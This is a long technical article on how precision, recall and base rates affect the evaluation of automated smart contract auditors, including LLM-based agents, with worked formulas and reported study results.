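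| Gemma 3 12B | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| RWKV-7 13.3B | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite 16B | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

GPT-4's results are close to the original study's precision of 0.23 and recall of 0.88. The last two models raise far fewer false alarms, but they are not more precise, because they also miss most of the bugs. Gemma and RWKV-7 have nearly the same precision but clearly different J values, and Gemma finds almost three times as many bugs on average.

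However, a high J does not mean that most of the reported bugs are real. For the short-address bug, a flaw in how a contract reads its input, GPT-4 has a J of 0.71, one of its best results, but a precision of 0.06. The collection contains only one contract with this bug. GPT-4 found it in four of the five runs but wrongly flagged about 13 of the other 141 contracts per run. When a bug is this rare, even a fairly low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms.

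These figures illustrate the measures better than they represent current tools. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, the other models are small, and the researchers excluded reasoning models. Every contract in the collection has some vulnerability, so the "harmless" cases are contracts with a different bug. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation for including only vulnerable contracts, because this makes it impossible to fully assess a tool's false positive rate.

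### False alarms per line of code

*CTFBench* (Gulamov) measures false alarms on clean code without needing true negatives. It uses two sets of small contracts. Each contract in the first set contains one deliberately inserted bug, and the share of these bugs that a tool finds is its Vulnerability Detection Rate, which is recall. The contracts in the second set are supposed to have no bugs, and the Overreporting Index is the number of alerts on them divided by their lines of code. A language model, DeepSeek R1, judges whether each report describes the inserted bug and counts the false alarms. Gulamov proposes averaging three such trials.

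An Overreporting Index of 0.01 means one false alarm per 100 lines. If the same rate held for a 10,000-line project, its developers would get 100 false alarms.

Every alert on clean code is false, so nobody has to decide whether an unmatched finding is a mistake or a new discovery. The need to make that decision prevented OpenAI from measuring precision on EVMBench. The index also doesn't depend on how many bugs a project has. Precision can't be used to compare tools on clean code, because it is zero for any tool that reports anything. In *LogicScan* (2026), for example, GPTScan raised 12 false alarms on a set of widely used contracts and LogicScan raised 18. Other tools in the comparison raised many more, but their precision was also zero.

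Gulamov argues that reporting the two measures separately is more informative than F1, which can hide whether a tool did well through recall or precision. Tools A and B are an example. But the Overreporting Index is only as reliable as the claim that the second set has no bugs. Small contracts also lack the cross-contract checks that confuse tools on full projects, so the figure of 100 false alarms could be far too low for a real protocol.

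The naming problem also affects CTFBench. Its code repository, auditdbio's *CTFBench*, describes the Overreporting Index as the proportion of total alerts that are false positives. On contracts without bugs, that proportion would be 100% for every tool that raised an alert. According to the repository, its script counts "false positives or non-critical advices", so harmless style suggestions may raise a tool's score.

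### Pooling findings or averaging over projects

An evaluator who tests a tool on several projects can pool all the findings or calculate precision for each project and take the average. Suppose a tool produces these results:

| Project | Findings | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending protocol | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Exchange | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Vault | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All findings pooled | 105 | 19 | 18% |
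| Average of the three projects | | | 50% |

Someone who has to check all 105 findings should expect 18% of them to be real. The 50% average describes the typical project and doesn't reflect that nearly all the findings in the largest report were false positives. The evaluator also has to decide how to treat a project on which the tool reports nothing, because its precision is 0/0. Excluding such projects, or scoring them as 0% or 100%, changes the average but not the pooled figure.

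The GPTScan results show the same effect. The tool's precision was 57% on the contest projects, where it reported 70 positives, and 91% on a set of past attack victims, where it reported 11. The average of the two is 74%, but pooling the positives gives 62%. Adding the 13 false alarms from the presumably clean projects lowers the pooled precision to 53%.

Averaging recall over bug types can also give a single contract a lot of influence. In Iuliano and colleagues' experiment, Gemma missed the only short-address contract in every run. Gemma's average recall over the nine bug types is 0.83, but it would be 0.93 without that type, and the pooled recall is 0.96. Microsoft raises the same objection to OWASP's scanner benchmark, which weights every category equally regardless of how few samples it has.

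### How certain is a precision from 30 findings?

In the earlier example of a lending protocol, 6 of the tool's 30 findings were true under the strict rule, a precision of 20%. The tool might do better or worse on similar code simply by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying precisions that are reasonably consistent with the result. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For an observed precision p from n findings, its limits are:

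(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With p = 0.2 and n = 30, the interval runs from about 10% to 37%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that most of this tool's findings are false under the strict rule, but can't tell whether one in ten or one in three is real. With 60 real findings out of 300, the interval would narrow to between 16% and 25%.

Tool B's precision of 75% comes from only four findings, and its interval runs from 30% to 95%. Tool A's interval runs from 9% to 23%, so B is very probably more precise, although its exact precision is highly uncertain. Recall needs an interval too. *SAEFUZZ*'s fuzzer found 9 of the 11 vulnerable contracts, which is consistent with a recall anywhere from 52% to 95%.

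The formula assumes that findings are independent, but findings from one project often aren't. Five false alarms that stem from one misunderstanding provide little more information than one, so the true interval is wider. With enough projects, an evaluator can use a bootstrap instead. Each repetition draws whole projects at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculates the pooled precision. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Running the same tool five times on the same contracts shows how much its answers vary, but it doesn't replace testing on more contracts. Iuliano and colleagues acknowledge that their small collection leaves wide confidence intervals even with five runs, especially for the rarest bugs.

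## How the rarity of bugs lowers precision

A tool can be right about nearly all harmless code and still produce mostly false alarms if the bug is rare, as GPT-4's search for the short-address bug showed. The base rate, which is the proportion of examined items that are vulnerable, was 1 in 142 in that search.

### The base-rate formula

Suppose a tool examines N functions and the base rate is b. Then bN functions are vulnerable and (1 − b)N are harmless. With recall R, the tool correctly flags bRN functions. With false positive rate F, it wrongly flags (1 − b)FN. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

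precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Consider a tool with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| What the tool examines | Items | Vulnerable | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test set that is half vulnerable | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| The functions of one project | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| The same functions, each checked for ten bug types | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 499.5 | 1.6% |

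The tool has the same recall and false positive rate in every row. Only the amount of harmless material per bug changes.

Written as a ratio, the formula gives b/(1 − b) × R/F true positives for each false positive. R/F is 16 for this tool, so on the balanced set the tool produces 16 correct warnings for each false one. On the project it produces 16/99, or about one correct warning for every six false ones.

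For half of the warnings on the project to be real, the false positive rate F would have to fall to bR/(1 − b), or about 0.8%. With ten bug types, it would have to fall to 0.08%. Better recall would hardly help. If the tool found all 10 bugs at the same 5% false positive rate, its precision on the 1,000 functions would rise only from 14% to 17%.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that scans computer logs for break-ins. The paper starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

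Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful such a system can be.

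These inputs are assumptions, not measurements. In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson also expects the problem to persist, because faster computers will write more log records without a proportional increase in intrusions. Large codebases can have a similar problem.

### Why candidates can multiply faster than bugs

Precision falls when the number of things to check grows faster than the number of bugs. Size alone does not lower precision, because a project with twice as many functions and twice as many bugs has the same base rate. Checking for more bug types can lower it, as in the table above, and so can checking how functions work together.

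Many attacks on DeFi protocols depend on a sequence of calls, in which one function calls a second, which calls a third. Suppose a deposit function can call any of three functions, each of which can call any of four helpers. These eight functions give 12 possible sequences from the deposit function to a helper. Adding a fifth helper that all three functions can call would create three more sequences.

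*DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counted these sequences in 47 projects that attackers had exploited. The projects had 4,121 functions and 13,730 possible call sequences. Of those sequences, 55 were vulnerable, a base rate of 0.4%. The precision column below shows what the tool from the earlier example would achieve if it checked each sequence separately.

| Project | Functions | Call sequences | Vulnerable sequences | Precision with R = 80%, F = 5% |
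|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodestar | 7 | 2 | 1 | 94% |
| WECO | 26 | 26 | 1 | 39% |
| MonoX Finance | 96 | 361 | 1 | 4% |
| RoeFinance | 313 | 2,123 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Paraluni | 138 | 2,741 | 1 | 0.6% |
| All 47 projects | 4,121 | 13,730 | 55 | 6% |

Paraluni has fewer than half as many functions as RoeFinance but more sequences, so the number of sequences depends on how functions call one another as well as on how many functions there are. The eight projects with more than 500 sequences contain 73% of all sequences but only 9 of the 55 vulnerable ones.

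However, Cao and colleagues labelled only the sequences involved in a known attack. A large protocol may well have had other bugs that nobody exploited, so the true base rates could be higher. Vulnerability lists from contests are longer, averaging about 18 accepted vulnerabilities per project in ScaBench, though most of these are less serious.

The experiment does not give a false positive rate for sequences, because the researchers let DeFiScreener report only as many sequences per project as they already knew to be vulnerable. They measured false alarms for individual functions, on a larger set of 207 attacked projects. DeFiScreener compares each function with functions from past attacks and flags close matches. It found all 160 of the functions labelled as vulnerable and wrongly flagged 38 others out of 16,775, for a false positive rate of 0.2% and a precision of 81% on functions. (The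 published figure of 84% also counts attacks that involve sequences.) When the researchers accepted looser matches, false alarms rose to 136, which raised the false positive rate to only 0.8% but lowered precision to 54%.

The perfect recall is less impressive because the tool's library included records of the attacks it was meant to find. But the effect on precision matches the formula. When about 1% of functions are vulnerable, raising the false positive rate by less than one percentage point can turn a report with few false positives into one where nearly half the findings are false.

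### When the calculation fails

The formula is correct if all three inputs come from the same set of items. Mistakes arise when someone measures R and F on one set and assumes they will stay the same on another.

The false positive rate depends on the harmless code being scanned. GPTScan's was 16% on contest projects but 4.4% on widely used ones. The rate may also rise in large projects, where the check that makes a function safe is often in another file. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), a study of tools on whole non-blockchain projects, identifies missing context from other functions as a major source of false positives for both LLM-based and traditional tools.

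The ten-type example also assumes that the tool has the same false positive rate for every type. A well-designed tool would not check for reentrancy in a function that makes no external calls, so its average false positive rate over the ten types could be well below 5%.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, a tool produces an average of 50 false alarms per thousand harmless items, whether its mistakes are independent or clustered. But independence affects how many functions a developer has to look at. If a tool makes ten independent checks on a harmless function, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one. If the checks all fail together because the tool has analyzed the function incorrectly, the chance is only 5%. Across 990 harmless functions, the tool would flag about 400 in the first case and 50 in the second.

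The calculation is least suitable for an LLM auditor that reads a whole project and writes a short report. An auditor that lists at most 20 findings cannot raise 500 false alarms, however large the project. Its false positive rate per function then falls as the project grows, though it may also miss more bugs.

### Which metrics change with the base rate

Recall is the share of vulnerable items that a tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Adding more harmless items of the same kind therefore changes neither rate, nor does it change balanced accuracy or Youden's J, which combine the two. It does lower precision and F1, because false positives increase while true positives stay the same. The table shows how a tool with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% performs at four base rates.

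| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 | 88% | 88% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 | 94% | 88% | 0.18 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 | 95% | 88% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 95% | 88% | 0.002 |

Accuracy even improves as the warnings become less reliable. The last column gives F1 for a program that flags every item without analyzing it. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the base rate, b, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). This program scores 0.67 on a balanced test set, so an F1 of 0.67 on such a set is no evidence that a tool can detect anything.

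The ranking of tools by precision stays the same at every base rate, because it depends only on R/F. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect false citations, shows that a tool can rank well and still have low precision. If 2% of citations are false, GPT-5.1's precision is 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are correct. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision on a balanced set would be 67%.

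Rankings by F1 can reverse. *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests three programs that look for contracts written by attackers, rather than for vulnerable ones. Its data contain 455 attackers' contracts and 20,000 harmless ones, a base rate of 2.2%. The paper reports recall, the false positive rate and balanced accuracy, and the precision and F1 figures below are calculated from the formula.

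| Program | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 at a 50% base rate | F1 at 2.2% | Precision at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinDet | 92% | 4.83% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 30% |
| Skyeye | 81% | 0.34% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 84% |
| Lookahead | 65% | 0.14% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 91% |

FinDet, the researchers' own program, has the highest balanced accuracy of the three but the lowest precision. A reader who saw only the balanced accuracy would not expect 70% of its warnings to be wrong. FinDet may still be the right choice for someone who would rather check two false alarms than miss an attack, and it handles unfamiliar kinds of attack much better than the others.

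### What ROC curves hide

Many detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more bugs but also causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Since neither axis depends on the base rate, the curve looks the same whether bugs are common or rare.

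This makes ROC curves useful for comparing detectors across datasets, but they can make a noisy tool look good. On the horizontal axis, which runs from 0 to 100%, false positive rates of 0.8% and 5% are close together, but in the project with 1,000 functions and 10 bugs they give precisions of 50% and 14%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) gives a more extreme example from network security. If a system is usable only with a false positive rate of at most 0.01%, then 99.99% of the area under its ROC curve describes settings that nobody would use. A detector can therefore have the larger total area and still be worse at the false positive rates that are usable in practice.

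A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so false alarms that are barely visible on a ROC curve can pull it down sharply. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that the curve for random guessing also changes with the base rate. It is a horizontal line at that rate, so the area under it is 0.5 on a balanced set but 0.09 when there are ten harmless items for each vulnerable one.

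*TaintSentinel* (Rezaei, Monrat and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of a program that detects predictable random numbers in smart contracts, a flaw that lets attackers cheat at lotteries. The researchers tested one version on a small set in which most contracts were vulnerable and another on 664 contracts, of which 41 were vulnerable. The area under the ROC curve barely changed, from 0.951 to 0.940, but precision, calculated from the paper's counts, fell from 90% to 54%.

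Precision fell even though the second version wrongly flagged 4% of the safe contracts, compared with 17% for the first. With the first version's rates, precision on the larger set would have been about 26%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the base rate, because the researchers trained the versions separately and used different thresholds. The first set also had only 24 safe contracts, so the 17% is a rough estimate.

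The choice between the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve depends on how people will use a detector's scores, not simply on how rare bugs are. Some researchers recommend the precision-recall area whenever the items of interest are rare, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that rarity alone does not justify this. Correcting a mistake in a detector's ranking improves the ROC area by the same amount wherever the mistake is, but improves the precision-recall area more if the mistake is near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits a developer who will read only the first few warnings, but may not suit one who mainly fears missing a bug with a low score.

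A ROC curve and a base rate are enough to calculate the precision-recall curve. Many LLM auditors list findings without scores, so their results are a single point on either plot.

### PrimeVul and the collapse of earlier scores

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an unrealistic dataset can badly mislead researchers about how well a detector works. Its dataset, PrimeVul, contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions from open-source projects, mostly outside blockchains, which gives a base rate of about 3%. StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 of 68.26% on an earlier dataset, BigVul, but the same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised the score only to 18.05%.

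The rarity of bugs explains little of this collapse. The researchers also tested StarCoder2 on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. It flagged 77% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's pairs and 2% of those in PrimeVul's. This is a drop in recall, which does not depend on how common bugs are.

Much of the difference probably came from data quality. In a manual check of BigVul's supposedly vulnerable functions, only 25% were labelled correctly. Nearly 13% of the vulnerable functions in its test set were exact copies of training examples. PrimeVul removed the copies, used stricter labels and put newer code in the test set than in the training set. Ding and colleagues also tried to correct for the rarity of vulnerable functions by penalising mistakes on them up to 40 times as heavily during training, but this barely helped.

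"Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models: How Far Are We?" argues that F1 is a poor guide when bugs are rare, and proposes measuring the share of bugs a detector misses when its false positive rate is at most 0.5%. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 missed 90% under this limit. It found about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions in the test set and raised up to 126 false alarms on the 25,216 harmless ones.

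These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. *Reva* (2026) describes a newer detector that uses a language model's internal representations of the code. On PrimeVul's test set, it matches or beats agents built on the same model, with fewer false positives. Other recent work has gone back to balanced data. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), which tests GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among others, uses 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and 435 harmless ones. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) also uses matched pairs. Pairs are a good test of whether a model can recognise a repair, but the precision measured on them applies only when half the code samples are vulnerable.

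### Converting a published precision to another base rate

A reader can convert a published precision without knowing the tool's recall or false positive rate. Suppose a paper reports a precision of 90% on a balanced test set, and the reader expects 1% of a project's functions to be vulnerable:

1. Turn the precision into a ratio of true to false positives. Here, 90% means 9 to 1.
2. Divide by the test set's ratio of vulnerable to harmless items, which is 1.
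3. Multiply by the project's ratio, which is 1/99. The result is 1/11, or one true positive for every 11 false ones.
4. Turn the ratio back into a precision. One true positive in 12 warnings is about 8%.

In symbols, with published precision p, test base rate b₁ and project base rate b₂, the new ratio is:

q = p/(1 − p) × (1 − b₁)/b₁ × b₂/(1 − b₂)

The converted precision is q/(1 + q). Brabec and Machlica give an equivalent formula that uses the counts of true and false positives. Recall stays the same, so the reader can recalculate F1 from recall and the new precision.

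The method also works for a whole precision-recall curve. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tested a simple classifier on artificial data with equal numbers of positive and negative items, then predicted its curve for a set with one-tenth as many positives. The prediction closely matched the real curve. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes converting every result to one agreed base rate so readers can compare precision across datasets.

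Real code is less predictable than artificial data, so it helps to estimate precision with more than one false positive rate. On the contest projects, GPTScan had a precision of 57% at a base rate of 21%. At a base rate of 1%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 5%. The lower false positive rate measured on widely used projects would raise this to 16% if recall stayed the same. The base rate of an unaudited project is also unknown, although past audits of similar code can suggest a range.

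Balanced datasets for smart contracts are often too small for a reliable conversion. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Reasoning Approaches for Error Detection in Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) uses 200 vulnerable contracts and 200 safe ones. ScBench, the dataset from *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, has 378 vulnerable contracts and 275 safe ones, so a program that flagged every contract would have 58% precision.

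Suppose a tool finds 80% of the bugs in the set of 400 and raises no false alarms. Its measured precision is 100%, and the conversion gives 100% at any base rate. But a tool with an actual false positive rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 200 safe contracts. At a base rate of 1%, that false positive rate would lower precision to 35%. To rule out a rate that high, the evaluator would need to test the tool on many more safe contracts, and adding vulnerable ones would not help.

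## What measurements on full projects show

Published precision figures for automated auditors on real contracts range from under 1% to more than 50%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers scanned and what they counted.

### Static analysers that flag almost everything

The idea that these tools flag everything comes from tests of static analysis and symbolic execution. *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Durieux and Abreu, 2019) tested nine tools, including Slither, Mythril and Oyente, on 47,518 deployed contracts. At least one tool flagged 44,589 of them, or 94%. The abstract gives 97%, which does not match the paper's counts. Oyente alone flagged 73%, mostly for arithmetic errors.

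The large number of warnings suggests many false positives, but this experiment can't measure precision because nobody knew which contracts were really vulnerable. Durieux and Abreu instead measured how often the tools agreed. At least one tool reported an arithmetic bug in 37,597 contracts, but four or more tools did so in only 937.

Agreement between tools doesn't prove that a vulnerability is real either. One of the nine tools, HoneyBadger, detects honeypots, which are contracts that only seem vulnerable and take funds from anyone who tries to exploit them. It identified 19 honeypots with a fake reentrancy bug, and three other tools had reported reentrancy in 15 of them.

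Durieux and Abreu also tested the tools on an early version of the SmartBugs collection, with 115 labelled bugs in 69 contracts. Together the nine tools found 48 of the bugs, a recall of 42%. Mythril found the most, 31, but it reported 215 vulnerabilities in total. Across all nine tools, 122 of the 769 reported vulnerabilities matched a label, or about 16%. Some of the rest may be real bugs that nobody had labelled.

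These contracts average 55 lines, so results on them are weak evidence about a DeFi protocol. *GPTScan* gives a better idea of how many warnings larger code produces. It ran Slither on 388 projects totalling 472,000 lines and got 13,144 warnings. At that rate, a developer with a 10,000-line project would have about 280 to read. *GPTScan* checked the 146 warnings about unauthorised transfers, and all of them were false. It did not check the other 12,998, which were about problems the GPTScan tool does not look for, so the test doesn't measure Slither's overall precision.

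### Early language models on exploited contracts

David, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?*, tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 52 DeFi contracts that attackers had exploited, which cost users about $956 million in total. They asked the models 38 yes-or-no questions about each contract, one for each type of attack. A "yes" counted as a true positive only if the real attack had been of that type.

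| Model | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32 | 740 | 41 | 44% | 4.1% |
| Claude v1.3 | 26 | 578 | 47 | 36% | 4.3% |

The paper's main recall figure, 40%, is the average of the two models. GPT-4 answered "yes" about 15 times per contract, and on average 14 of those answers were wrong.

The low precision is partly a result of the test's design. Only 73 of the roughly 1,900 answers that the researchers scored for each model should have been "yes", a base rate of 3.8%. A program that answered at random would have had about the same precision. GPT-4 did hardly any better, because it said "yes" to 44% of the real vulnerabilities and to 40% of the cases where the correct answer was "no".

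In a second experiment, David and colleagues wrote five new contracts, inserted either 2 or 15 bugs into each, and asked the same 38 questions. With 15 bugs per contract, GPT-4 found 59 of the 75 bugs and raised 37 false alarms, a precision of 61%. With 2 per contract, it found 2 of the 10 and raised 38 false alarms, a precision of 5%. Precision fell because there were far fewer bugs to find and GPT-4 missed a larger share of them, while the number of false alarms hardly changed.

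Both models did better on the contracts with 2 bugs when the researchers simply asked for a review of the code, each finding 6 of the 10 bugs. The researchers did not count false positives in those reviews, so the effect on precision is unknown.

GPT-4 also did worse on longer code. It found 12 or 13 of the 15 bugs in one contract, but only 2 after David and colleagues pasted in the imported library code, which made the contract about five times as long. This test used a single contract, though full projects are far longer.

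As in the SmartBugs test, the reference list was probably incomplete. The researchers knew how attackers had exploited each contract but not what other bugs it contained, so some of the 740 findings counted as false positives may have been real bugs.

### GPTScan on small and large projects

GPTScan, also from 2023, asks a language model narrower questions and then checks the answers with program analysis. Its precision was 91% on projects that had been attacked but 57% on projects from Code4rena contests. The 13 attacked projects were tokens with about 2 files each, while the 72 contest projects had about 36 files each. The researchers suggest that the contest code was more varied, and that the simple token contracts could trigger only a few kinds of false alarm.

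Part of the drop comes from the base rate. Real vulnerabilities made up 14 of the 34 checks on the token projects (41%), but only 48 of the 232 on the contest projects (21%). At the higher base rate, precision on the contest projects would be 78% instead of 57%, which accounts for more than half of the gap. GPTScan was also more likely to flag harmless code in the large contest projects, where its false positive rate was 16%, than in the small token projects, where it was 5%.

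Chance may have played a role too, because the 91% comes from only 11 positives. Its 95% confidence interval is 62% to 98%, compared with 45% to 68% for the contest projects.

The same study also tested MScan, a commercial scanner, which found 7 of the 12 price-manipulation bugs in the token projects with no false alarms. But its makers had based some of its rules on the same attacks, even matching the names of particular functions and variables, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new code.

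The contest result also depends on how the researchers treated new discoveries. GPTScan found nine vulnerabilities missing from the Code4rena reports, and the researchers added them to the reference list. If each of the nine counts as one true positive, precision against the original reports would have been 31/70, or 44%, instead of 57%. Adding a tool's own discoveries to the list also raises its recall slightly, because nobody adds the bugs that both the tool and the contestants missed.

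### Three tools on 30 Sherlock contests

The lowest precision figures come from January 2026, when Hu and colleagues compared Heimdallr with three existing tools on the 30 Sherlock contests with the largest prizes since the start of 2025. The three were GPTScan, LLM-SmartAudit and Hound, and the last two each use several cooperating language-model agents. A modified version of ScaBench's scoring program compared each tool's findings with the contest reports by location and type of bug.

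| Tool | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost per 10,000 lines | Time per 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScan | 1.37% | 2.50% | 0.018 | $8.25 | 5 minutes |
| LLM-SmartAudit | 31.36% | 0.99% | 0.019 | $1.26 | 2 hours |
| Hound | 0.64% | 19.80% | 0.012 | $9.60 | 7.6 hours |

The F1 scores are nearly equal, but the tools would be useless for different reasons. LLM-SmartAudit found almost a third of the bugs, but a developer would have to read about 100 findings to reach each one. About one in five of Hound's findings were correct, but it missed more than 99% of the bugs.

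When Heimdallr flagged something that was not in the contest report, the researchers checked it by hand and counted it as a true positive if it was a real bug. They describe no such check for the other three tools, so the published precision of those tools is probably too low compared with Heimdallr's, which was above 50% with every model.

A recheck would probably not have raised LLM-SmartAudit's precision even to 10%, because about 9 in every 100 of its unmatched findings would have to be real bugs that everyone in a well-paid contest had missed. A recheck might have helped Hound, whose precision would rise from 20% to 30% if one in eight of its unmatched findings were real.

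GPTScan's result needs more caution. The tool looks for only ten types of bug, whereas the Sherlock reports include every accepted High and Medium finding, so its recall was bound to be low. It also still ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. In GPTScan's original test, contest projects cost about $0.19 per 10,000 lines to scan, less than a fortieth of what Hu and colleagues paid, which suggests that they ran the tool quite differently.

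Hu and colleagues' table gives percentages without counts, and Hound's precision of 19.80% and recall of 0.64% are hard to reconcile if they describe all 30 contests pooled. That precision requires at least 20 correct findings. If 20 bugs were 0.64% of the reference list, the list would contain about 3,100 bugs, or more than 100 per contest, whereas ScaBench's projects average 18. The percentages may instead be averages over the contests, in which case 19.80% is not the share of all Hound's findings that were real.

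Hound did much better on a different set of bugs, taken from 50 costly real-world attacks. It identified 20% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 5.5% for GPTScan and 9.7% for LLM-SmartAudit. This test was easier in one respect, because a finding could count if it got only the bug type or only the location right.

### Current agents on EVMBench

A September 2026 study by Gao and colleagues reports both recall and precision for much newer models. They ran agents on EVMBench's 40 projects with and without access to the 83 auditing skills described earlier. The table shows the results without skills. F1 is calculated from the paper's counts.

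| Model | Agent program | Listed bugs found (of 120) | Findings reported | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 79 | 274 | 65.8% | 28.8% | 0.40 |
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 62 | 308 | 51.7% | 20.1% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Antigravity | 47 | 170 | 39.2% | 27.6% | 0.32 |
| GLM-5.1 | OpenCode | 36 | 298 | 30.0% | 12.1% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Codex | 34 | 290 | 28.3% | 11.7% | 0.17 |
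| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenCode | 34 | 387 | 28.3% | 8.8% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 32 | 314 | 26.7% | 10.2% | 0.15 |

The agents' reports listed between 4 and 10 findings per project, so a developer could check a whole report in a few days even if most of the findings were wrong. Slither's few hundred warnings per 10,000 lines take much more work to check.

Running DeepSeek, all three agent programs found nearly the same number of bugs, but they reported between 290 and 387 findings. In this test, the number of bugs found depended more on the model than on the agent program, though the program made some difference to how many other findings the agent reported.

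Giving GPT-5.5 access to the skills raised the number of bugs it found from 79 to 97, and its precision rose from 28.8% to 33.1%. Gao and colleagues then repeated the experiment twice.

| Run | Found without skills | Precision without skills | Found with skills | Precision with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 28.8% | 97 | 33.1% |
| 2 | 79 | 32.6% | 95 | 33.5% |
| 3 | 78 | 34.5% | 100 | 30.9% |
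| All three pooled | 236 of 360 | 31.8% | 292 of 360 | 32.4% |

Recall improved every time, but precision did not. Without skills, GPT-5.5's precision varied by almost six percentage points between runs, even though it found nearly the same number of bugs. The precision gain in the first run is well within that variation.

The pooled results are still encouraging. Over the three runs, GPT-5.5 with skills reported 159 more findings and found 56 more listed bugs, so about 35% of the additional findings were matches, slightly more than in the original reports. If the skills had only made the agent less cautious, that share should have been lower than in the original reports.

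The other agents used the skills much less. GPT-5.5 loaded at least one in all 40 projects, Gemini did so in 13, and Opus 4.8 never did. With skills available, Opus found 64 bugs instead of 62 and reported 340 findings instead of 308. Those differences can't come from instructions it never loaded, so they give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. DeepSeek found two or three fewer bugs in each program when skills were available, which is also too small a change to mean much.

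Recall gives every listed bug the same weight, but a few bugs account for much of the prize money. Running in OpenCode, DeepSeek found 34 bugs without access to skills and 31 with it, but the share of the total prize money those bugs accounted for fell from 19.6% to 1.3%.

### Why these precision figures are too low

Gao and colleagues calculate precision by dividing the number of listed bugs an agent found by the findings it reported. In the first run without skills, 195 of GPT-5.5's 274 findings earned no credit. But EVMBench's list leaves out Medium bugs and anything the contestants missed, so some of those findings may have been real bugs.

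The short list also limits precision. An agent that reports 274 findings can match at most 120 bugs, so its precision cannot exceed 44% even if every finding is accurate. GPT-5.5's 28.8% is about two-thirds of that maximum.

The published figure is therefore a lower bound on the share of findings that were real. If 60 of the 195 other findings were real bugs, precision would be 139/274, or 51%. Nobody has checked those findings, so the number of real bugs among them could be much lower or higher than 60.

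A lower bound is valid only if the matches are correct. OpenZeppelin considered four of EVMBench's entries impossible to exploit, but an agent still gets credit for reporting them. Removing all four from GPT-5.5's total would lower its precision only to 27.4%. The judge model may also have accepted some wrong findings, although newer judges rarely did so in Peng and colleagues' test.

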